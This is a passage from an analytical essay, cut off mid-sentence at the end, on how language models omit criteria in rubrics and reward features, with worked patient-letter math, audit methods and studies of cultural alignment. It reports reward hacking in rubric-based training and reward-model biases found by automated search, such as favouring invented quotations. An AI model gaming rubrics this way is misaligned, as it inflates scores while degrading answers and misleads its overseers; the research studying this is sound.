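The best direct evidence that models leave things out is still RubricBench, where Zhang and colleagues found the gap of about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics. Of the five rubric-writing methods, the worst missed almost three quarters of the human criteria. The best missed nearly half, even though its prompts started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

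More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 58.0% with a full rubric of its own, 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, and 85.3% with eight. The judge model isn't the main problem either, since human evaluators also did worse with model-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they picked the preferred response 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

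These figures come from deliberately hard pairs. In some, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, so a rubric that checks surface features will often favour it. The gap could well be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Later methods haven't solved the benchmark. *Rubricon* reports 59.8% for its own rubrics, the best of six methods, even though it counts only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10. On four other benchmarks, it compared how generated and expert-written rubrics rank the same responses. The average correlation was 0.428, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. GPT-5.1 wrote the generated rubrics, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

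Zhang and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which ranged from 54% to 76% across the five methods. They count a model's criterion as a hallucination if it doesn't match any of the annotators' criteria, whereas the word usually means something false that a model has made up. If the annotators for the patient letter had all come from group 1 and the model had written "involves the family", the benchmark would have counted that as a hallucination.

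The measure therefore treats the annotators' standard as the truth. Nine people wrote the rubrics, a mix of practitioners in the fields covered and PhD candidates in computer science or related subjects. A criterion matches a human one only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so even a slightly vaguer version of the same idea counts as a "hallucination".

Another analysis in the same paper suggests that most of these criteria weren't made up. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was, without comparing it to the annotators' list. It gave the lowest rating, reserved for invented or irrelevant requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The rater is itself a language model and may share the assumptions of the models it rated, but 17.9% is still far below both 54% and 76%.

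The accuracy gap is harder to dismiss, because the preferences came from existing datasets and not from the people who wrote the rubrics. But some of the omissions may also be disagreements. In one case, a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and not calculate from a guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3%. Inventing a rate is a fault if the user doesn't notice it. But many people would prefer a rough figure with the assumption stated to a question, and the human rubric doesn't allow for that preference.

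### Training on an incomplete rubric

A benchmark can show that a rubric has gaps, but not how training on that rubric affects a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. One judge model scored answers against the rubric criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

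One problem was scoring errors, which increasingly gave the chatbot credit it didn't deserve when the judge was weak. In medicine, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. Training improved completeness and other criteria that check whether something is present, but factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. A longer answer with more claims has more chances to satisfy a list of things to mention, and these rubrics did little to penalise the extra mistakes. The researchers describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational. The judges without a rubric were also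 language models, so their preference for the original reflects those models' standards.

This result suggests that leaving the family out of the rubric has a more serious effect than giving the same score to letters that do and don't mention relatives. Training may also change how much the letters say about the family, because a system that gains points for each additional treatment option may use the space it previously gave to relatives.

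Two recent methods try to find gaps before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model test its own rubric by writing a bad response that still meets every criterion, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second copy of the model confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric to catch it. On nine sets of response pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with a rubric written in a single pass to 77.1% with a repaired one.

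This works well for factual errors, which any competent copy of the model can detect. For f2, one copy would have to write a letter that leaves out the family, and another would have to rate this as seriously lowering the letter's quality. If the model omitted f2 because it doesn't treat leaving out the family as a flaw, its copies probably won't either.

The method in *Rubricon* also searches for missing criteria, but a later step could remove f2 even if someone had added it. The system collects responses from a stronger and a weaker model and drops any criterion that the weaker model meets noticeably more often, assuming that better models give better answers. This is a reasonable way to remove misleading criteria, but if the stronger model usually wrote to the patient alone and the weaker one often mentioned relatives, the system would delete "involves the family" as misleading.

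### Why an omission is harder to correct than a wrong weight

Bayes' rule tells a learner how to update a belief when data come in. For the belief that f2 matters to readers, it gives

$$P(\text{f2 matters} \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{f2 matters})\; P(\text{f2 matters})}{P(\text{choices})}$$

If the prior probability $P(\text{f2 matters})$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the choices are, even after a million of them. A learner who starts at 1% reaches 71% after seeing a reader make five choices between two letters, if each choice is three times as probable when f2 matters as when it doesn't. Statisticians call the advice to avoid priors of zero Cromwell's rule.

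Language models seldom assign anything a probability of exactly zero. The zero usually comes from the next step, when a developer keeps only the ten highest-scoring features or a prompt asks only for the most likely one. A feature the model rated 2% likely to matter is then treated the same as one it rated absurd.

A low weight is different because the feature is still in the formula, so data can raise the weight, as a person's choices could for the coffee-carrying robot. This can be slow, and it requires examples that vary in that feature.

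ALGAE falls somewhere in between. It starts without the missing feature, but whenever the robot's behaviour still looks wrong, it asks the model again and shows it how that behaviour differs from the demonstration. A feature that seemed unlikely from the task description alone may seem much more likely next to a demonstration that plainly depends on it. But the loop can stop before the feature is added, because a reward without it can sometimes reproduce people's choices exactly.

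### The patient letter in numbers

Let f1 measure how fully a letter sets out the patient's options and f2 how far it involves the family, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Letter A scores (0.9, 0.2) and letter B scores (0.6, 0.9). Both groups value both features, but group 1's weights are (1, 0.2) and group 2's are (0.6, 0.8).

| | Letter A | Letter B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.94 | 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78 | A |
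| Group 2 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08 | B |

Now suppose a language model proposes only f1, and the hospital fits a reward to group 2's choices. Under the choice model from the robot studies, readers in group 2 pick B with probability $e^{1.08}/(e^{1.08}+e^{0.70})$, or about 59% of the time. To reproduce that rate, the fitted reward has to place A 0.38 below B. The only difference it can use is that A scores 0.3 higher on f1, so

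$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{0.70 - 1.08}{0.9 - 0.6} = \frac{-0.38}{0.3} \approx -1.27$$

The number depends on how often the group picks B. A single choice of B would show only that the weight is probably negative, because a more negative weight always makes that choice more probable.

Group 2's true weight on f1 is 0.6. These readers want to know their options, and they chose B because it involves the family. The reward cannot represent that reason, so their choice counts as a dislike of options.

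The general rule comes from regression, where statisticians call the error omitted-variable bias. Write $\Delta f_1$ and $\Delta f_2$ for the differences between the two letters in a pair. If the hospital fits the gaps in reward by least squares using f1 alone, the weight comes out as

$$\hat\theta_1 = \theta_1 + \theta_2\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sum \Delta f_1\,\Delta f_2}{\sum (\Delta f_1)^2}$$

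Here $\delta$ is the average change in f2 per unit change in f1 across the pairs. With only letters A and B, $\delta$ is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.33, and the formula gives 0.6 + 0.8 × (−2.33) = −1.27, as before. The formula is only approximate when the hospital fits choices over many different pairs instead of reward gaps.

The error disappears if the readers don't care about f2 or if f2 varies independently of f1. Neither is likely for group 2 in a one-page letter, where more space for relatives leaves less for options and so makes $\delta$ negative. The fitted weight falls below zero when $\delta$ is below −0.75 for group 2, but only when it is below −5 for group 1. With letters A and B, group 1's fitted weight is 0.53 instead of 1, but it still has the right sign. The omission therefore does much more damage to the group that cares more about the missing feature.

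Pooling the groups doesn't solve the problem. If half the readers come from each group, they choose A about 47% of the time, and the fitted weight on f1 is about −0.36. The reward therefore penalises letters that set out the options, even though every reader in the sample wants them set out.

The damage grows when a system uses the reward to write new letters. The next table adds a letter that does both things well and one that does neither.

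| Letter | f1 | f2 | Group 2's true reward | Fitted reward without f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | −1.14 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.08 | −0.76 |
| Does both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.26 | −1.14 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward gives its highest score to the letter group 2 would like least, while the letter they would like most ties for the lowest score. A system trained on this reward would learn to write letters without explanations.

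More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If thousands of readers from group 2 compared A with B, the estimate would stay near −1.27, only with less uncertainty. Letters in which f1 and f2 vary independently would bring the weight on f1 close to its true value, but the reward would still leave out the family.

Wrong weights are much easier to correct when the feature list is complete. Suppose the hospital has both features but starts with group 1's weights. It asks readers in group 2 to compare A with the letter that does both, which differs from A only in f2. They prefer the letter that does both about 64% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.56 and a weight on f2 of 0.56/0.7 = 0.8. Their choices between A and B then give f1 a weight of 0.6, so two comparisons recover both weights if enough readers answer each one.

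A weight of −1.27 on setting out the options is strange enough that someone might notice it and ask what is missing, but the same omission can also produce a weight that looks sensible. If the hospital's more thorough letters tended to do better on both counts, $\delta$ would be positive. At $\delta$ = 0.5, the fitted weight on f1 would be 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 for group 2 and 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 for group 1, so the hospital would conclude that the two groups want almost the same letter.

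## How to test whose judgments a model's resemble

For the patient letter, an audit of whose judgments a language model's resemble could have six steps:

1. Choose the reference groups.
2. Ask each group, and the model, to list in their own words what makes a good letter.
3. Compare the lists.
4. Write letters that differ in the listed features, and have everyone choose between pairs of them.
5. Estimate from the choices how much each feature counts for each group and for the model.
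6. Measure how closely the model's weights match each group's.

Most of these steps come from research on human judgment that is older than language models.

### Choosing groups and collecting lists

The researcher should choose the groups before seeing the model's answers, because with enough groups, one will resemble the model by chance. It also helps to check how much the members of each group agree, since an average can hide disagreement like that among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. One way is to divide a group at random and compare the halves. If the halves match each other poorly, a poor match with the model is weak evidence that its judgments differ from the group's.

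A close match isn't always desirable, either. Weller and Barkett (2026) compare models with organisations' past decisions in *Whose Alignment?* and point out that those decisions may contain discrimination that nobody would want a model to copy.

For the second step, anthropologists have a method called free listing. They ask people to name everything that belongs to some topic, without offering categories, and treat items that many people name early as more salient. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, adapted this to language models by asking each model for ranked lists many times, with different prompts and settings. They measure salience with an index called Smith's S:

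$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \frac{L_j - R_{ij} + 1}{L_j}$$

$N$ is the number of lists, $L_j$ is the length of list $j$, and $R_{ij}$ is the rank of item $i$ on it. Lists without the item add 0. Suppose four readers from group 2 write lists. One puts the family first of four items (1), another puts it second of five (0.8), a third puts it third of four (0.5), and the last doesn't mention it (0). The family's salience is 2.3/4, or about 0.58.

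Someone also has to decide which items mean the same thing. Wigler and Tsfasman used a language model to extract the items and software to group those with similar meanings. If such software merged "talks to my daughter too" with "has a warm tone", f2 would disappear before anyone compared the lists, so people from each group should check the merging.

The wording of the question can also affect which items a model lists. If the prompt mentions "patients and their families", a model that lists the family may only be repeating the prompt. Wigler and Tsfasman therefore measure what share of the items are close in meaning to words in the question. They also shuffle items between models 1,000 times to see how much overlap would occur by chance.

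A model asked to answer as a reader from group 2 would probably still produce mostly its own list, so it is a poor substitute for real readers. Wigler and Tsfasman gave nine models five invented personalities and tested whether a simple classifier could tell which model and which personality had produced a list. It identified the model 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Within a single model's lists, it identified the personality 32.3% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The study tested personalities rather than cultures, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a model can imitate readers from group 2.

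The third step needs two numbers for each group. If $M$ is the model's list and $G$ is the group's, they are

$$\frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M|}$$

One can measure the overlap between a model's features and a group's as the share of the group's features that the model names, or as the share of the model's features that the group names. Suppose two groups each list ten features and the model lists eight, of which seven are on group 1's list and four are on group 2's. The model then names 70% of group 1's features and 40% of group 2's. Group 1 names 88% of the model's features, and group 2 names 50%.

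RubricBench counted a model's extra features as hallucinations. In an audit they are differences, and the researcher can ask group 2 whether they care about those features after all. The lists should be of similar length, because a model that names a hundred features will cover almost anyone's list.

### Turning choices into weights

The lists don't show how much people would give up for each feature. To find out, the researcher combines all the lists and has everyone judge the same letters. Combining the lists keeps f2 in the test even if the model left it out.

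The idea of inferring weights from judgments owes a lot to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model in the mid-twentieth century. A person often can't observe a quality directly and has to infer it from visible cues. For example, a shopper can judge whether a banana is ripe by its colour, but not by its sticker. The lens model separates how well each cue predicts the truth from how heavily the judge relies on it. It usually treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, like the linear rewards in the previous section.

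The letter has no agreed truth for the cues to predict, so the audit compares two judges with each other. Weller and Barkett compare an organisation with a language model by fitting the same kind of regression, with the same cues, to the decisions of each.

Researchers can also examine a language model more closely than they can a person. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the model's side as two lenses in series. The first turns the text's cues into part of the model's internal representation, and the second turns that representation into an answer. A model might fail to represent that a letter ignores the family, or it might represent this and give it no weight. Its choices would look the same in both cases, but a researcher might be able to distinguish the two by examining its internal representations.

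The test letters can come from a conjoint experiment, a method popular in political science. Researchers might describe two election candidates by the same list of attributes, choose the value of each attribute at random, and ask people which candidate they prefer. Randomising the letters this way makes f1 and f2 vary independently, which removes the omitted-variable bias described in the previous section.

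The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average effect of one attribute value compared with another, across combinations of the other attributes. Suppose each letter either has or lacks each feature, and choices follow the same formula as in the robot studies. With group 2's weights of 0.6 and 0.8, involving the family raises a letter's chance of being chosen by about 18 percentage points. With a language model's weights of 1 and 0.1, the increase is about 2 points.

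Regression works back from such choices to the weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_1\,\Delta f_1 + \beta_2\,\Delta f_2$$

Here $\Delta f_1$ and $\Delta f_2$ are the differences between letters A and B on the two features. Each feature must be on the same scale for everyone, because changing its units would change its weight.

### Comparing the weights

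Weller and Barkett compare two sets of weights by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each set is drawn as an arrow:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the letter, it gives these results:

| | Weight on f1 (options) | Weight on f2 (family) | Cosine with the model |
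|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.995 |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.677 |

For group 2, the calculation is (1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (1.005 × 1) = 0.677. The model's judgments are almost the same as group 1's and quite far from group 2's.

The cosine ignores the overall size of the weights. This is useful because a model that gives the same answer every time will have larger fitted weights than people who sometimes change their minds, even if they have the same priorities. But it also means that a model with only a slight preference for one letter over another can have the same cosine as one with a strong preference.

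Groups 1 and 2 prefer different letters even though the cosine between them is 0.745, so a cosine of 0.677 doesn't mean 68% agreement. Features that everyone values can also raise the cosine substantially. If the audit added correct spelling and everyone gave it a weight of 2, the model's cosine with group 2 would rise to 0.935, but they would disagree about the family as much as before. An audit should therefore publish the weights as well as the cosine.

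### Why a fixed list can't reveal an omitted feature

Suppose the hospital skips the free lists and tests only f1, because the model proposed it. If all the test letters treat the family the same way, regression gives the model a weight of 1 and group 2 a weight of 0.6. The cosine between two single positive weights is always 1, so the model appears to match both groups perfectly.

If the hospital uses letters A and B from the previous section instead, the result is just as misleading in the other direction. Group 2's fitted weight is −1.27 and the model's is 0.77, so the cosine is −1. The hospital would conclude that the model's judgments are the opposite of group 2's, without learning that the disagreement is about the family.

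Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since cues they didn't code are missing from the weights and so from the cosine. A longer fixed list of cues makes an omission less likely, but whoever writes the list still decides what the audit can find.

PRISM is a public dataset in which people from many countries rated the answers of 21 language models. They first reported in a survey how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. The feature most strongly associated with the ratings was length, which was not in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The difference was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt, the strongest of the measures designed to match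 the survey's attributes.

People also perceived longer answers as more factual, so length may partly stand in for perceived factuality. But participants also raised length themselves when they could write freely. At least 7% asked for shorter answers and at least 24% for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the coding rules missed most such requests. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight when rating other conversations. The open questions revealed a feature that the fixed survey had missed, which is a good reason not to skip the second step.

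### Stated importance and revealed weight

It would be much easier to ask the model how much each feature matters than to study its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether such answers can be trusted in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave models pairs of options with four attributes, each marked low, medium or high. In one version, the options were drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years. It then had to name the attribute that mattered most.

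Freedman and Toni fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. Across three topics and eight model settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models chose quite systematically. But the attribute the model named matched the one that contributed most in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model to score each attribute in a separate conversation did no better, at 61.3%.

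Some of these mismatches matter little because the two attributes contribute almost equally. The model's answer differed from the regression result 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top attributes were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly.

The regression could also be wrong, and the model right, about which attribute drove a choice. To check, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. The regression is therefore the better guide to what drives the model's choices, though it is far from perfect.

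The models' answers were still of some use. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute as most important in fewer than 1 in 300 cases. Asking a model may be good enough for ruling out absurd features, but it is less reliable for the letter, where both features matter and must be compared. Weller and Barkett also found that stated and fitted weights diverged in their test on bank credit decisions.

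People's stated priorities can also seem not to match their ratings. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people who said they cared more about an attribute didn't reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on a text measure of it. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from poor measures rather than from people misunderstanding their own priorities. For example, counting cautious phrases was a poor measure of how safe people thought an answer was. Freedman and Toni's study avoids this problem because its prompts state the level of each attribute.

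For the letter, this means comparing the readers' choices with the model's. If a researcher compared what group 2's readers say about the family with how the model chooses, any gap could come from the difference between saying and choosing rather than a difference in values.

### Simulated readers

Recruiting readers is the expensive part of the audit, and some researchers hope that language models can replace them. Hung and colleagues tried this by repeating six published conjoint experiments, on topics such as immigration, housing and climate agreements, with five models. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same pairs of profiles that person had seen.

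All five models passed the easiest test, which was to match how often the profiles people chose contained each attribute value, in all 13 experimental setups. None passed the hardest test, which was to match individual respondents' choices, in any setup where the data allowed the comparison. On the tests in between, the models often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and they did worse still on differences between subgroups. Their estimates also varied a lot between models.

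Averages can match even when the trade-offs differ. Suppose 50 of 100 real readers pick a letter that only sets out the options, and the other 50 pick one that only involves the family. Of 100 simulated readers, 50 pick a letter that does both and 50 pick one that does neither. Each feature appears in half of the chosen letters in both groups, so comparing averages shows no difference, even though every real reader gave up one feature for the other and no simulated reader did.

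Hung and colleagues deliberately used cheap models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, that are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models might do better. But the six studies were already published, so the models may have learned some of the results in training and looked more accurate than they are. The more recent *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares models' choices between pairs of policy proposals with those of people in Chile. The models agreed with the human choices 53% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%, and a predictor based on how popular each proposal was did better.

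Simulated readers could still help the hospital try out its letters and find confusing questions before it pays real readers. They can't serve as group 2 in the audit itself, because the audit is meant to test whether a model's judgments resemble that group's.

### Labels and answer formats

Even when models are compared with real people, the same test can work differently for the two. Social scientists often use vignettes, short descriptions with randomly varied details, because people's responses to them reveal prejudices they would hide if asked directly. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments, each with eleven models and about 500 people.

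In one experiment, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had only learned to continue text, rated them 0.18 points lower than men, while the version trained to follow instructions rated them 0.05 points higher.

The further training may not have removed the prejudice, because the instruction-trained models still tended to choose stereotypical answers on another test, which asked ambiguous questions about people from different groups. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the polite behaviour that models learn in training. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they studied only open models from earlier generations. The possibility is still a reason to keep labels for religion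 or nationality out of the test letters unless the audit is about them, since a model might react to the label instead of to whether the letter involves the family.

How closely a model's judgments resemble people's can also depend on the form of its answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares eleven models with people on scenarios in which a government restricts rights. None of the models differed significantly from people when answering on a five-point scale, but nine did when writing open-ended answers. The human ratings came from only four computer science students rating 20 scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general. The change between formats is more informative, because the human ratings stayed the same. If the hospital wants a model to write letters, it should check the model's letters as well as its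 choices between pairs.

### How much of "Western bias" comes from the survey

Many studies report that language models' values are closest to those of people in Western countries. A common method uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes according to how their residents answer value surveys. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Researchers put the same questions to a model, calculate its position and look for the nearest countries.

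Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined how stable these positions are. They asked twelve models ten questions about matters such as happiness, religion, abortion and national pride, in 30 versions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

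$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between wordings. Its denominator is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 usable pairs, or 42%. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

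All ten models that could be placed on the map nevertheless landed in its self-expressive half. Nguyen and Ahmad confirm the broad Western pattern but question the usual explanation, that the training text is mostly Western. If that fully explained the pattern, a model trained on Arabic text should move towards Arab countries. They tested AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic, but couldn't place it because it refused to answer the question about national pride and sometimes others. When they filled in the missing answer with the middle of the scale, only as an illustration, the model landed closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Three Chinese-developed Qwen models also landed in the self-expressive half.

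Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western pattern reflects the survey as researchers have given it to models more than it reflects the training text. Their study shows that the cause of the pattern is unsettled, but not that the survey is the main cause. A refusal to answer doesn't reveal a model's values, and they asked every question in English, even of models meant for Arabic or Chinese speakers.

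The noise-to-signal ratio divides by the difference between models, so it would be high if all twelve models held nearly the same position, however far that position was from most countries. A high ratio means that the survey can't be used to distinguish the models from one another, though it might still distinguish models from people. The finding that models as a group lean towards self-expression is therefore better supported than any claim that one model resembles, say, Sweden more than Canada.

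An audit of the letter should include the same checks, using several wordings, repeated runs and the languages the readers speak. It should also count refusals separately, since treating them as stable answers would make a model that often refuses look reliable. The result can be useful despite some noise. If the model's weight on f2 varied from 0 to 0.3 between wordings, its cosine with group 2 would range from 0.60 to 0.80, but its cosine with group 1 would stay above 0.98. The hospital would know that the model is closer to group 1, though not exactly how far it is from group 2.

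### Automated searches for reward-model biases

Collecting features by hand takes time, and people may not think of the odd things a reward model favours. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let language models do the search:

1. A language model looks at sampled answers and their rewards and proposes attributes that might raise the reward.
2. Another language model rewrites answers to add or remove one attribute while changing as little else as possible.
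3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which version it prefers.
4. The system keeps the attributes that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats the test.

An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. Finally, the researchers retest the remaining candidates with three different rewriting models and remove any that people wouldn't find undesirable.

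They tried the method on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top open model on a leading benchmark for reward models. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 held up clearly for both the reward model and the judge. In conversations about politics, the reward model preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature through spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model favoured answers with invented quotations from officials. The search has an advantage over a fixed list of features, because few people would have included triple spaces in one.

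Its weakness is that it uses Claude as the judge in place of people. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they report are plainly undesirable. This is true of triple spaces but less obvious for another attribute on their list. When a user wanted support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model preferred answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Claude didn't prefer those answers, so the reward model's preference counts as a bias, though some people would call the suggestion considerate.

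An audit of this kind finds disagreements between the reward model and the judge, so it misses any assumption they share. In the patient letter example, suppose a reward model favours letters that speak to the patient alone. If Claude prefers them too, the system discards this attribute as harmless, and the researchers' final check can't restore it because that check only removes candidates. If a different reward model favoured letters that involve the family and Claude didn't, the system would report f2 as a bias.

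Anyone who can choose between two letters could replace Claude as the judge. Readers from group 2 could do it, but they would have to start in the first round. If they only checked the final list, the system would already have removed the attributes Claude favored.

They would also need a suitable mix of letters. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step proposed them. That step worked best when some of the sampled answers had the relevant attribute and others didn't. If every sampled letter addressed only the patient, the system would probably not propose "involves the family" in the first step, and group 2's readers might never judge it.

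## Evidence on cultures

Few datasets of human choices cover enough countries to estimate how much weight people in different cultures give each feature. The largest comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In each Moral Machine scenario, a self-driving car is about to kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which to spare. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices between groups that differed in features such as age, sex, species and group size. The site varies these features at random, so it works as a conjoint experiment and gives direct evidence of how visitors weigh them. The evidence is limited to weighting because the site's designers chose the features. Neither a visitor nor a model can add another, such as whether somebody in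 the road is a passenger's child.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put such scenarios to 19 language models. They wrote 460 scenarios in English and used Google Translate to turn them into 107 languages. To discourage refusals, they ended each prompt with the start of an answer about whom the car should save. For each of six features, they calculated how often a model spared one side, such as humans over pets, and compared this with how often people did. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of percentages, written as numbers from 0 to 1:

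$$\text{MIS} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left(p_i^{\text{human}} - p_i^{\text{model}}\right)^2}$$

A perfect match scores 0, and the largest possible mismatch scores about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, which is equivalent to being about 25 percentage points off on every feature. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because its choices were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets every time, which people don't do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in another Moral Machine test, where larger models shared people's overall priorities but applied them almost without exception.

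The scoring method probably accounts for some of this. Jin and colleagues set each model to give its single most likely answer, while the human percentages summarise many people who disagree. If 70% of people took the same side on each of the six features, a model that always sided with the majority would score 0.73, while a model that chose at random would score 0.49, which counts as a closer match. A poor score therefore shows that a model's choices are spread differently from people's, but the model may still rank the features in the same order.

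Jin and colleagues also checked whether models did worse in less widely spoken languages, and most didn't. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.57 in Maltese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is encouraging, although the number of people who speak a language is only a rough guide to how much text in that language a model was trained on.

Similar scores across languages also don't show that a model knows anything about each culture. Countries' weights have a lot in common, so a model that answered identically in every language could match most countries about equally well. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the example of Japan, which had the weakest preference of 130 countries for sparing the larger group. Even there, being in the larger group raised the chance of being spared by 37 percentage points.

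Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, looked for cultural differences more directly. They tested twelve model versions in the ten languages of the Moral Machine website, using the site's own translations. Five versions gave too few usable answers, and three chose more or less at random. The other four weighted features differently across languages, but none reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters that countries form in the human data. The test was rough because Spanish was the only language representing the Southern cluster and no prompt named a country.

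The two studies disagree about Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues found that it was among the three models that matched people most closely. Vida and colleagues found that it matched them least, tending to spare pets over humans and fewer people over more. Their prompt told the model that it was a self-driving car, described two outcomes and asked for a "1" or a "2". If the model gave the number of the group to save, when the number meant the group that would die, its apparent priorities would be reversed. Vida and colleagues didn't test this, though they suspect that wording explains why their results for GPT-3.5 differ from an earlier study's. Until someone repeats the comparison with several prompts, it's safer not to read either result as Llama's moral priorities.

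These models are now far behind the best ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on nine features. A model's distance from the human weights fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human weights, especially among smaller models. Model size may therefore explain much of the poor match found in 2024.

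But Takemoto compared every model with a single set of weights pooled from the whole world. A larger model could approach that average by moving closer to some countries' weights and further from others'. The pooled weights also come from people who chose to visit a website, who aren't a representative sample of any country. Finding out which countries' weights the larger models most resemble would require calculating a separate distance for each country.

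### Which symptoms go with depression

A list of symptoms is also a set of features, and the symptoms patients report to doctors differ between cultures. In one clinical study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reproduce this pattern.

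They gave each model a persona, such as a Japanese person with depression, and had it choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Five of the symptoms were bodily, such as tiredness, and nine were psychological, such as a sense of worthlessness. The personas were American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese and Indian, and the researchers ran each prompt 100 times. They then calculated

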